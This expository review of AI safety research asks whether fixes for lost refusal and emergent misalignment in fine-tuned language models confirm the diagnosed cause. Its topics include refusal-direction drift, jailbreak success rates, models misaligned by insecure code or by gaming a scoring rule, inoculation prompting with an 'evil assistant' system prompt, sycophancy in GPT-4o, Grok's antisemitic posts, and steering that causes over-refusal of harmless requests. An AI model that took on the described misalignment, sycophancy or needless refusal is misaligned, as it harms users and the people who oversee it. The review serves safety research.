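In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes along the refusal direction contribute to the loss of refusal. They fine-tuned three chat models on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 ordinary dialogues, and did not intend any of this data to weaken safety. They recomputed the refusal direction during training and compared it with the original. It drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first pass through the data.

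They then repeated the training with an added penalty on movement along the original direction. For each token of a training answer, at each layer, the penalty is

α |r·x − r·x₀|

where r is the refusal direction, x is the current activation, x₀ is the activation before fine-tuning, and α sets the strength. Unlike the one-sided penalty in BLOCK-EM, this one applies to movement either way. In the most effective version without extra safety data, the researchers used a strong penalty early in training and then removed it.

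Du and colleagues compared this treatment with SWAT, an existing method that shifts more of the learning to parts of the network that can be changed with less harm to safety. SWAT does not use the refusal direction, so it counts here as an untargeted fix. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that the model answered without a recognised refusal phrase.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Direction constrained | SWAT |
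|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 20.5% | 27.8% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 37.9% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 33.5% | 55.9% |

Constraining the direction prevented much of the loss in every model. Accuracy on the reasoning task was at least as high as after ordinary fine-tuning, so the models had still learned the task. The constraint also reduced the drift, as intended. These results make it more likely that changes along the refusal direction contribute to the loss. However, the targeted fix didn't have a consistent advantage, since SWAT did better in LLaMA3.

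The rates are also averages over two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak, and a model may resist jailbreaks poorly while still refusing plain requests. For the plain requests, Du and colleagues report a harmfulness score from 1 (harmless) to 5. On one set, LLaMA2's score rose from 1.03 to 2.02 after ordinary fine-tuning. It was 1.14 with the constraint, 1.17 with SWAT, and 1.12 when the researchers instead added 1,000 safety examples to the training data.

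All three treatments protected LLaMA2's refusal of plain requests about equally well. Its average was lower with the constraint because of the jailbreaks, on which adding safety examples worked less well (the average success rate with those examples was 35.3%). For LLaMA3, SWAT had the better average, but the constraint scored better on plain requests (1.13, against 1.73 with SWAT). The comparison between targeted and untargeted fixes therefore depends on whether the diagnosis is supposed to explain failures on plain requests or on jailbreaks.

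Du and colleagues report that safety examples also help stabilise the refusal direction, so the success of this untargeted treatment is compatible with their diagnosis. The penalty on movement along the refusal direction acts at every layer and on every answer token, so some of the protection may come from limiting early changes to the model in general. A stricter control would instead penalise movement along another direction that normally drifts as much during fine-tuning.

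### Strengthening the direction after fine-tuning

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tried to repair models whose fine-tuning was already complete. They took the refusal direction r from the original chat model and edited weights in one layer of the fine-tuned model so that the layer's output h became

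h′ = h + α(r·Πh)r

Here Π keeps the part of the output that lies in the dimensions most active on harmful prompts. The edit strengthens a signal in proportion to how much of it is already present, and it should have less effect on harmless prompts.

The researchers applied the edit to five models fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. On 100 plain harmful requests, the edit reduced the attack success rate for the finance version of Gemma 2 from 21% to 0%. The other four models started at 0% or 1%, so they had hardly lost their refusal of plain requests. Most of the reported improvements concern jailbreaks or harmful requests specific to a profession. The study's evidence about how to restore refusal of plain requests therefore comes largely from one model.

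Chhabra and colleagues also examined what fine-tuning had changed in the medical version of Llama 2. At the layer they edited, the output along the refusal direction on harmful prompts was about a quarter lower than in the original model. Changes to that layer's own weights explained almost none of the drop. The layer was receiving a weaker signal from earlier layers, and the edit compensated for this without reversing whatever had weakened the signal.

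The success of a repair is a poor guide to the damage, as a comparison of two refusal directions shows. Chhabra and colleagues extracted one direction from the original model and another from the fine-tuned medical model. Fine-tuning had weakened the output along both by a similar amount. In a simpler version of the edit, strengthening the original model's direction lowered the success rate of one optimised jailbreak from 31% to 4%, while strengthening the fine-tuned model's direction lowered it only to 25%. The amount of damage can't explain this difference, which they attribute to how selectively the edit acts on harmful prompts.

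Before the repair, the model in this analysis had an attack success rate of 0% on plain requests. The analysis helps explain why fine-tuning made the model easier to jailbreak, but the Gemma finance model would have been better for studying lost refusal.

Untargeted changes to a model can appear to repair it without restoring any mechanism. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of a model that they had fine-tuned on data containing 10% harmful examples. Harmful output became less frequent as the noise increased, but accuracy on the fine-tuning task also fell sharply. Their score measures harmful content rather than refusal, so a model too damaged to write useful instructions can score as harmless. Such damage is an unlikely explanation for the Gemma result, because Gemma's scores on general benchmarks fell by at most five points. Still, repeating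 the weight edit with other directions would show how much of its effect depends on choosing the refusal direction.

### Activations from harmless prompts

A restoration experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) shows how much the choice of control can matter. Kwon worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which normally refused harmful requests. The experiment began with the model in a condition where it answered almost all of them, although its weights were unchanged. Kwon then altered activations while the model was answering, to find out what would restore refusal.

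When Kwon replaced the full activation at the start of the answer with the average activation from harmful prompts, refusal returned in 100% of cases. Replacing it with the average from *harmless* prompts also restored refusal in 100% of cases, at every layer, so the first result is not strong evidence that the model had stopped refusing because it lacked a signal of harm at that point. Kwon concludes that inserting either activation disrupts the answer in progress, after which the model reverts to refusing.

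The replacement therefore works whether or not a missing harm signal was the cause, so its success should barely change confidence in the diagnosis. Comparing it only with no intervention would not have revealed this, because refusal was near zero without the replacement.

Kwon next tried a narrower intervention, adding only a direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts. The controls were random directions of equal length, perpendicular to the harm direction. The table also includes a later experiment with a vector equal to the model's average activation while refusing minus its average while complying.

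| Intervention | Refusal restored | Control | Refusal with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation from harmful prompts | 100% | Full activation from harmless prompts | 100% |
| Harm direction, layer 12 | 48% | Random directions | 14% |
| Harm direction, layer 8 | 33% | Random directions | 16% |
| Difference between refusing and complying | 74% | Random direction | 0% |

The harm direction exceeded the random average by 34 percentage points at layer 12 (95% interval 22 to 46) and by 17 points at layer 8 (6 to 28). These effects are much smaller than 100%, but they are better evidence because they isolate the part of the restoration that is specific to the harm direction. Random directions account for the other third to a half, roughly. The layer 12 result also held when Kwon computed the direction from 200 prompts and tested it on 100 others, where it restored 42%, against 13% for random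 directions.

Restoration varied widely across the 24 random directions, from 0% to 60% at both layers, so at least one did better than the harm direction. If we treat the harm direction as one more random draw, the chance of a draw doing at least this well is no lower than 2 in 25, or 8%. The experiment supports the claim that the harm direction is better than a typical random direction, but it is weaker evidence that the harm direction is exceptional.

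The added signal helped to restore refusal even though the model had initially recognised the harm. At the end of the prompt, a classifier gave an average harm score of 0.975 to requests the model went on to answer and 0.966 to requests it refused. Even the specific part of the effect therefore doesn't show that the model had failed to recognise harm.

The 74% result came from prompts that Kwon had not used to calculate the vector, and a similar experiment on Phi-3-mini restored 69%, against 2% for a random direction. Kwon interprets the success as evidence that refusal depends on a state with many dimensions, which a single direction captures poorly. However, the intervention adds one averaged vector, so it also steers along a single direction. Kwon calculated that vector while the model was already writing refusals, so the vector may carry information about the words of a refusal as well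 as the decision to refuse. Adding it could make the model start writing "I'm sorry" without correcting the reason it complied.

The same control would work on a model that lost refusal through fine-tuning. A researcher could replace some of the fine-tuned model's activations on a harmful request with the original model's activations on the same request, then repeat the test using the original model's activations on a harmless request. If both replacements restored refusal equally often, the repair would be little evidence of what fine-tuning had removed.

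## Fixes that work without touching the diagnosed cause

In Kwon's experiment, activations from harmless prompts restored refusal just as well as activations from harmful ones, so the repair did not work by supplying a missing signal of harm. Many other fixes can succeed even when the diagnosis is wrong. A fix may be so general that it would work whatever the cause, or it may counteract the failure without reversing its cause. Sometimes the test has changed rather than the model. A random direction controls for few of these possibilities, so each kind of fix needs its own comparison.

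### Retraining on harmless data

Wang and colleagues misaligned a copy of GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it briefly on correct answers. After 35 steps of four examples each, training on secure code had lowered misalignment to 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

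A researcher might have believed that this model turned malicious because it had picked up false medical beliefs. The obvious treatment, training it on good health advice, would have worked almost perfectly, even though the model had never trained on bad health advice. In the odds calculation, the denominator for a fix like this is close to 1, so its success is almost no evidence of which mechanism was at fault.

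The two treatments differed on other measures. At the end of retraining, the model retrained on secure code wrote insecure code less often than the one retrained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original domain reverses more of the original training, while data from another domain mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading. They also tracked a broader set of misbehaviours, all of which declined. Some had still not returned to their original level after 180 steps, so the near-zero score at step 35 overstated the recovery.

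Harmless data also works when researchers mix it with the bad data from the start. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several treatments while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice. One treatment added randomly chosen harmless conversations, equal to 5% of the dataset. Another penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour:

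total loss = ordinary training loss + 0.1 × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. A third treatment penalised the distance between the new and original activations at every fifth layer. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, followed by the percentage on held-out questions from the training domain.

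| Training data | Untreated | Penalty on output probabilities | Penalty on activations | 5% harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 3.6 / 53.0 | 0.6 / 51.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 2.3 / 21.2 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 4.4 / 52.0 |
| Security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 24.4 / 17.7 | 1.4 / 17.2 |

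The penalty on output probabilities removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment in every case, even though it didn't target a specific mechanism. If a penalty on a suspected direction worked equally well, that alone would be weak evidence that the direction caused the misalignment, because a general constraint on the model would have worked too.

General restraint also had drawbacks. The penalty removed between 31% and 62% of the narrow misbehaviour, and it stopped the model from learning an arithmetic task in which the operator symbols exchange meanings. On the three levels with exchanged symbols, the ordinarily fine-tuned model reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the penalised model reached at most 1%. But the penalised model still learned to answer questions in Faroese, which the original model could not answer at all. It scored 44.6%, compared with 41.6% for the ordinarily fine-tuned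 model.

The harmless conversations removed 78% to 95% of the broad misalignment and left the narrow misbehaviour almost untouched. BLOCK-EM, which penalised 20 selected latents, had a similar result, with a 93% reduction in broad misalignment and a 4% loss on the narrow task. Since a small random sample of ordinary chat can produce nearly the same pattern as a targeted fix, the pattern is weaker evidence that the targeted fix found the link between the narrow task and the broad failure. The two experiments used different models and scoring, so a fair test would apply both treatments to the same model.

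Harmless data may act through the latents, so none of this is evidence against them. Kaczér and colleagues reason that training misaligns a model when a bad persona is the easiest way to lower the loss, and that harmless examples help because such a persona predicts them badly. So they selected conversations to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, then removed refusals. With medical advice, broad misalignment fell to 1.5%, compared with 4.4% for random conversations. With security advice, the selection made almost no difference (1.3% and 1.4%). Each figure comes from a single run, so the medical result supports the explanation only weakly.

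The penalty on activations did nothing useful and barely affected anything else. The model learned the altered arithmetic as well as it did without a penalty. At the chosen strength, the penalty was probably too weak to hold the activations in place, so its failure is not evidence about whether the size of the internal change matters.

### Steering towards honesty

A fix can improve a model's behaviour without reversing whatever made it bad. The honesty steering described earlier is an example. Researchers computed a vector from the original model's answers in 50 scenarios where an assistant either admits a past mistake or deflects questions about it. They applied the vector using two methods, each of which removed less than half of the misaligned answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes the effect as restoring honesty in the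 misaligned model.

The same steering also raises the honesty of a model that has nothing wrong with it:

| Model | Honesty score, no steering | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.3-70B | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuned on risky financial advice | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

Both models end up at almost the same level. Fine-tuning lowered the model's honesty by seven to ten points, depending on the measurement used for the original model, while steering raised it by about 30. As with adding the refusal direction, a fix that works this well on an undamaged model is weak evidence of what a damaged one had lost.

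With the first method, the similar endpoints follow almost directly from the formula. Let v be the honesty direction, scaled to length 1, and let ρ be how far an activation extends along it. If ρ is below a threshold m, the method moves the activation to a fixed target s:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the target is 5. An activation of −1 in the original model and one of −4 in the misaligned model both move to 5, so the result cannot show how large the deficit was, or whether there was one.

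The fact that the original model's vector still works does not establish the paper's further conclusion that misalignment training "does not rotate the honesty direction". If training had rotated the direction by 60 degrees, the cosine between the old and new directions would be 0.5. Each unit of steering along the old direction would still move the activation half a unit along the new one, and strong enough steering would make up the difference. Extracting the direction again from the fine-tuned model and comparing it with the original would test the claim directly.

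General damage to the model may also have contributed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the first method lowered the original model's score from 82.2% to 65.8%. Much ordinary text fell below the honesty threshold in this model, so the method altered activations that didn't need correcting. The second method, which shifts an activation in proportion to its distance below the threshold, lowered the score only to 78.9%. It also removed slightly more misalignment, so general damage probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Applying both methods to a random direction in the misaligned model would show how much of the effect depends on honesty.

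### Response length

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a reason to be careful about diagnosing a failure from the speed of re-alignment. One such diagnosis is that the damage may have been one small internal change, such as a persona that training had switched on, because 140 examples can undo it.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. In the second phase, misalignment fell sharply within 40 examples. In the third phase, the risky advice no longer misaligned the model. Brief training on safe answers appeared to have both repaired the model and made it immune to the risky advice.

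But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues rewrote each safe answer to roughly match its risky counterpart in token count and repeated the training, the third phase did misalign the model again. The apparent immunity had come from the difference in length, not from the safety of the answers.

In their abstract, Rao and colleagues make the broader claim that apparent rapid re-alignment "largely disappear[ed]" once they controlled for length. Their experiment supports this less clearly, because the length-matched run also showed re-alignment, and the change they describe most plainly is the return of misalignment in the third phase. They used one model and mainly one dataset, so the result does not overturn the findings on GPT-4o. It does mean that the number of examples a repair needs is a poor measure of how deep the failure goes.

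Length could have this effect in two ways, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Longer answers contain more tokens, so the same number of examples gives the model more training. A model trained on long answers may also write longer answers during the test. These have more room for caveats, so the judge may rate them as more aligned even when the central advice is no better, and part of the improvement would then come from the way alignment was measured. Researchers could address the first problem by measuring the amount of training in tokens rather than examples, and the second by comparing answers of similar length or having the judge score only the central recommendation.

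### Prompts that ask for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting is a fix in which researchers request the unwanted behaviour during training and drop the request afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, examples of gaming a scoring rule, and unpopular aesthetic preferences. They began every training example with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that read "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they tested the models without this prompt, broad misalignment was much rarer in all three cases, though the models had still learned the narrow behaviour.

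Tan and colleagues explain the effect by how surprising the training answers are. A helpful assistant would seldom write insecure code, so training has to change the model a lot to make such answers probable, and one way to do that is to change the assistant's character everywhere. If the prompt already describes the assistant as malicious, insecure code is less surprising, so training pushes the model less towards a general change. Preventative steering works on the same logic but uses an added vector instead of an instruction. The explanation also fits the original control experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code requested for a security course caused little broad misbehaviour.

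This suggests that the untreated failure occurs because the model infers malice from the training data and generalises it. The success of the malicious prompt seems to confirm this diagnosis, particularly for aesthetic preferences, where the answers aren't harmful.

However, the treatment also makes every training example begin with a sentence that is absent from the test. The model may learn to misbehave when it sees that sentence and otherwise behave much as before, and this could happen regardless of the sentence's content. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* calls this effect conditionalization and looks for it in seven experimental set-ups, most of them from earlier work on inoculation.

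The main test replaced the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant one, such as a statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise or an instruction to be a perfume designer in New York. The experiments also tested whether real inoculation prompts suppressed traits the researcher wanted to keep.

| Set-up | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Inoculation prompts also suppress the wanted trait |
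|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish in capital letters | No | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong |
| Gaming a scoring rule | Moderate | Strong |
| Programming exercises | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate |

In the three set-ups that cause emergent misalignment, irrelevant prompts also reduced misalignment, though less than inoculation did. Even switching from one neutral system prompt to another between training and testing made misalignment rarer. Someone who compares an inoculated model only with an ordinary one would attribute the whole reduction to inoculation, including the part that irrelevant prompts can produce.

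Another experiment replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with many different wordings, so that the model had no single sentence to associate with the behaviour. If much of the suppression depended on the fixed sentence, this should weaken it. Rewording eliminated the reduction in misalignment with insecure code, and most of the reduction in the scoring-rule set-up. But when the model learned French together with capital letters, rewording brought back the French, which the researcher wanted, and the capitals stayed suppressed. Varied prompts may also make inoculation itself less effective, so rewording isn't a clean test.

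Some of the prompts also asked for exactly what the training data contained, for instance harmful medical advice. Such a prompt can make the training answers so probable that the model has little left to learn. Broad misalignment would then be absent because the model learned little, as may have happened in Nadaf's ablation experiment.

Two experiments by Tan and colleagues are hard to explain by conditionalization alone. In the first, they compared an effective prompt with a placebo. The effective prompt described an otherwise helpful model whose code often contains a subtle error. The placebo kept most of the wording but didn't mention the error. Like the effective prompt, it was present throughout training and absent from the test, but neither it nor a meaningless string of characters prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code.

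In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B first learned that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. It was then trained on Spanish answers in capitals, with "You are Bob" as the system prompt. When tested without this prompt, the model had learned the capitals but not the Spanish, much as if the training prompt had asked for Spanish outright. The prompt did not have this effect on a model that had never learned about Bob. Since the prompt was the same in both cases, the difference must come from what the first model had learned about Bob. The corresponding experiment with Alice worked less well, so the effect isn't reliable.

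Differences between the models may explain the disagreement over irrelevant prompts. The conditionalization experiments used weaker models than GPT-4.1, with one training run per condition. Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation removed only a third to a half of broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B but worked well in the 32B version. If a model responds weakly to the content of the prompt, a larger share of the effect would come from the change of prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* concludes that genuine inoculation is the main effect when the method works well, and that the effect of changing the prompt varies too much between set-ups to estimate.

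A researcher can roughly estimate how much of the improvement in a particular model depends on the inoculation prompt's instruction by comparing three conditions. Suppose misalignment is 20% when training and testing use the same neutral prompt, 14% when training uses an irrelevant prompt, such as one about Venus, and 4% when it uses the inoculation prompt. The irrelevant prompt would also produce six points of the 16-point fall, so only the other ten depend on the instruction and bear on the diagnosis of inferred malice. The researcher needs to test several irrelevant prompts, because their effects differed considerably in the experiments. Even the ten-point fall wouldn't mean that the misbehaviour is gone, because Tan and colleagues could still bring it out with other system prompts.

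### Directions that open a new path

An intervention on activations can also work through a path that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. They studied patching, which copies an activation's component along some direction from one prompt to another. A direction can combine two parts: one that varies with the concept but has no effect on later layers, and one that could affect later layers but normally stays constant. Patching along this direction uses the variation in the first part to change the second, so the output changes as if the model normally used the direction.

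The same thing can happen with ablation. Take an activation with two coordinates, a and b. On prompts that trigger a failure, a is 2, and on other prompts it is 0, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do respond to b, but b is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The real cause is a separate signal c, which is 1 on the prompts that trigger the failure and 0 on the rest. The model misbehaves to the extent that b + c is above zero. A researcher who knows none of this ablates different directions on a prompt that triggers the failure:

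| Direction ablated | (a, b) afterwards | b + c |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 1 |
| a only | (0, 0) | 1 |
| b only | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Equal mixture of a and b | (1, −1) | 0 |

Ablating the mixture removes the failure, although neither part of the mixture caused it. The ablation pushes b to −1, a value it never takes in ordinary use, and this happens to cancel c.

Most of the usual controls would not reveal the mistake. On harmless prompts a and b are both 0, so the ablation changes nothing and the fix appears precise. Random directions in a large activation space would hardly ever reproduce the effect. Testing both removal and induction would not reveal the mistake either, because adding (1, 1) to the activation on a harmless prompt sets b to 1 and produces the failure.

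The risk of this problem depends on how the researcher found the direction. The average activation on failing prompts minus the average on other prompts is (2, 0), which lies entirely along a, and ablating it does nothing. A search that tries many directions and keeps whichever best removes the failure would choose the mixture. Directions optimised for their effect on behaviour are therefore more exposed to this problem than differences between averages. SAE latents fall in between, because the autoencoder learns their directions without reference to the failure, but researchers often choose among thousands of them by their effect.

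Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the argument in a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues. They argued that the technical definition of the illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would accept, and that the examples found in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Suppose a concept normally moves a and b together, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The mixture is then a fair description of how the activation varies, even though later layers don't use half of it. An inactive part is therefore not enough reason to reject a direction.

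The more informative check measures the direction in ordinary use, before any intervention. A researcher can split the direction into an active part, which affects later layers, and an inactive part, which doesn't, and record both on prompts that do and do not trigger the failure. If the active part is the same on both sets of prompts, the model wasn't using the direction to produce the failure. This check is easy in the example but harder in a real model, where almost every direction has some influence on a later layer.

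### Editing a fact in the wrong place

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that they could overwrite a fact in a model by editing layers that tracing had not picked out. Tracing, a method from earlier work, locates a fact by corrupting a prompt, restoring the activations at one layer at a time, and noting which layer brings back the right answer. The layers that did best in this test were not the best ones to edit. The tracing results helped somewhat to predict whether an edit would succeed in one variant of the editing task, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better.

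Makelov and colleagues offered their dormant paths as one explanation. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer, and it can achieve this from any point that can influence the output. If an edit to layer 6 changes where the model places the Eiffel Tower, this shows that layer 6 can affect the answer, but not that the model had stored the old answer there.

In 2026, Chhabra and colleagues, studying refusal, and Vetter and colleagues, studying persona latents, reported results that agree with this older one. In these actual safety failures too, the best place to intervene can differ from the place that fine-tuning changed.

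### A rollback and a deleted instruction

Companies repairing a deployed product have less time for controls, and their fixes are often coarser. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI reports that it first changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem, and then restored the previous version.

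The rollback is strong evidence that something in the update caused the change. OpenAI gave a more specific explanation: it believed that the update's modifications had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. These modifications included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, as well as an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

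This explanation is plausible, since people tend to give good ratings to answers that agree with them. But the rollback removed every modification at once. It would have worked equally well whether the cause was the ratings, the fresher data, or the two combined, so its success does not favour any of these explanations. To separate three modifications and their combinations, OpenAI would have to train up to eight versions of the model. Even then, the experiment would identify a cause in training, not a mechanism inside the model.

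The earlier change to the system prompt is a compensating fix. An instruction not to flatter users can reduce flattery whatever caused it, so its success doesn't show that the model became sycophantic because it lacked that instruction.

In July 2025, xAI reported a more selective investigation after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. The company said that an update to the code that feeds instructions to the bot had been active for 16 hours, and that the underlying language model was not the cause. It tested the effect of particular lines in the instructions, which it called ablations, and named three lines as responsible. One described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

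Testing lines separately can distinguish explanations that a full rollback cannot. If the messages stop when one line is removed but continue when another is removed, the first line made a difference that the second did not. The content of the three lines also fits the failure, because a bot told to match the tone of an extremist post may well produce extremist text. But xAI did not publish how often each version misbehaved, how many lines it tried, or whether deleting one of the three was enough. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether all three lines contributed or whether only one did and the others were removed with it.

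Deleting the three lines also cannot establish the stated claim that the language model was not the cause. It shows that the messages depended on those lines with that particular model. Another model given the same lines might have declined to repeat antisemitic claims. To find out how much the model contributed, xAI could have run the old and new instructions on several models and compared how often each combination produced such messages.

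## What side effects reveal about the diagnosis

A fix often changes behaviour it wasn't aimed at. For example, ablating Nadaf's persona subspace throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice. A side effect like this has three possible explanations, and each predicts a different result in a further experiment.

| Explanation | What happened | Further test |
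|---|---|---|
| The intervention was blunt | It changed other mechanisms along with its target | A weaker or better-aimed version keeps the benefit and loses the side effect |
| The mechanism has several functions | The model uses it for the failure and for something else | A healthy model relies on the mechanism for the other task, and the side effect remains however precise the intervention |
| The fix damaged a general ability | The failure needs that ability, so it disappeared too | Damaging the ability in some other way, without touching the mechanism, also removes the failure |

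More than one of these can be true. If the persona subspace lets the model represent every kind of bad character, it has several functions, and ablating it also removes a general ability.

### A narrow task that disappeared

Before running the experiment, Nadaf decided that the ablation should reduce narrow adherence by no more than five percentage points. Narrow adherence is the share of answers to financial questions that show the recklessness the model was trained on. The ablation reduced it from 90.2% to 0.0%.

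Both measures come from the same alignment score, so their collapse is weaker evidence than it seems that the ablation did too much. An answer about finance counts as reckless if it scores below 50, and an answer on another subject counts as misaligned if it scores below 30. The ablation raised the average alignment score by 59 points, to about 93. When nearly every answer scores that high, both measures fall to zero, so the two drops are largely the same result.

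The same problem affects Nadaf's test of the ablation during training on harmless advice, where adherence was a perfect 1.000. This result doesn't show that the ablation spares harmless learning, because adherence for that model means scoring high on alignment, and a treatment that raises every score guarantees high adherence.

The collapse rules out a model that stays reckless about money but behaves well elsewhere. It doesn't show why the recklessness disappeared. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser is itself part of the disposition that spreads to other subjects. If so, a fix could hardly remove that disposition without also removing the recklessness about money. Alternatively, the model may have been unable to represent a bad character at all while the ablation was on, and so could not learn to behave like one.

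Nadaf's other runs don't help to choose between these explanations, because no run substantially reduced misalignment while preserving the narrow behaviour. Adherence survived the ablation of a random subspace (0.894) and the filter on weight updates (0.819), but so did the misalignment. When the weights could change *only* along the subspace, both measures fell, misalignment by more than half and adherence from 0.801 to 0.507.

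Nadaf did not measure whether the model trained under ablation can still depict a bad character on request, although Nadaf had a suitable test. The test has 120 prompts, which ask for things like a villain's dialogue or an explanation of malware. It does not use the alignment score. For each prompt, it compares the probability of a competent answer in character with the probability of a refusal of similar length.

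This test would be most useful with the ablation switched on, because the model was trained that way. The simplest version would skip fine-tuning and check whether the original model can still write convincing villains with the subspace ablated. If it can, a general inability to represent villains would not explain the result. If it can't, the ablation would have prevented the misalignment however training normally produces it.

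### Depicting a bad author

Nadaf did use this test in a different experiment. Nadaf built an eight-dimensional subspace of the weights from the changes that fine-tuning had made in three misaligned models. Nadaf then fine-tuned the original model on bad advice again while preventing the weights from changing along that subspace.

The score on the 120 prompts is the log-probability of the in-character answer minus that of the refusal. It averaged 9.31 after ordinary fine-tuning, 3.50 with the constraint, and 9.56 when the constraint applied to a random subspace of the same size. With the constraint, the in-character answer was still more probable than the refusal on average, but by a factor of about 33 rather than the 11,000 or so seen after ordinary fine-tuning (geometric means).

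The constraint had this side effect but reduced misalignment very little. The judge rated 22.6% of answers as misaligned without it and 20.9% with it, a difference smaller than its standard error. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities of misaligned and aligned answers to unrelated questions, fell by 0.54 with the constraint and by 0.15 with the random constraint.

The random control shows that constraining an arbitrary eight dimensions doesn't harm the ability to depict bad authors. But the random constraint had almost nothing to block. Ordinary fine-tuning put about 17% of its weight changes (measured by squared size) in the chosen subspace, roughly a hundred times the share expected for a random one. The harm from constraining the chosen subspace could therefore still be due to the bluntness of the constraint.

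A weaker constraint would help separate the explanations. Nadaf planned one that removed four-fifths of the change along the subspace, but did not run it. If misalignment still fell while the depiction score returned to about 9, the two effects would be separable. If both effects shrank in proportion, the constraint may just make all text by bad authors less probable, which would lower both scores because both count such text as the positive case.

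### A narrow task that survived

BLOCK-EM, the training penalty on 20 selected latents, gave a more informative result because success at the narrow task fell by only 4.14% of its original level. Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured this on 30 to 100 held-out questions per domain, counting an answer as a success if it gave the kind of bad advice the model had trained on. For example, a model that had given bad advice on 80% of the questions would still give it on about 77%.

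Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe this as a demanding requirement, because the model has to keep one narrow kind of bad behaviour while losing the rest. Meeting it is useful evidence for the diagnosis, because a fix that made the model generally unable or unwilling to write harmful text should have removed the narrow behaviour as well. Suppose general damage and a specific effect on the spread of misbehaviour seem equally likely beforehand. If the narrow behaviour would survive with probability 0.8 under a specific effect and 0.1 under general damage, its survival raises the probability of a specific effect from 0.5 to 0.89.

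The researchers also checked how often the models refused to answer, because a model that refused every question would count as safe. Refusals stayed rare at every strength of the penalty.

The small loss on the narrow task seems to come from imprecise targeting. In one variant with a different selection of latents, Ustaomeroglu and Qu reduced broad misalignment by 97.7% while success at the narrow task rose by 40% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Preventing the misalignment therefore doesn't require losing performance on the narrow task.

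A model can give wrong financial advice without representing a bad character, for instance because it has learned false claims about investments. A model that can still do the narrow task might therefore be unable to write a villain, so the depiction test would be worth running on BLOCK-EM models too.

### Refusing harmless requests

A fix for lost refusal can seem to work perfectly if the researcher tests it only on harmful requests, because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on that test. Joad and colleagues therefore also measured refusals of harmless requests. They steered Gemma on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. The table gives the results for two directions, one computed from general safety refusals and one from incomplete requests.

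| Steering strength | Safety direction: harmful refused | Safety direction: harmless refused | Incomplete-request direction: harmful refused | Incomplete-request direction: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% | 94% | 20% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% | 92% | 38% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 94% | 47% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 88% |

Raising the strength from 10 to 60 along the safety direction improved performance on harmful requests by five points but worsened it on harmless ones by 74. At a strength of 10, steering seems to have reduced refusals of harmless requests from the original 50%, but this may be an artefact. For Llama, the researchers report a refusal rate of only 26% without steering, on prompts chosen in the same way, so the 50% baseline may not reappear when a model answers the prompts again.

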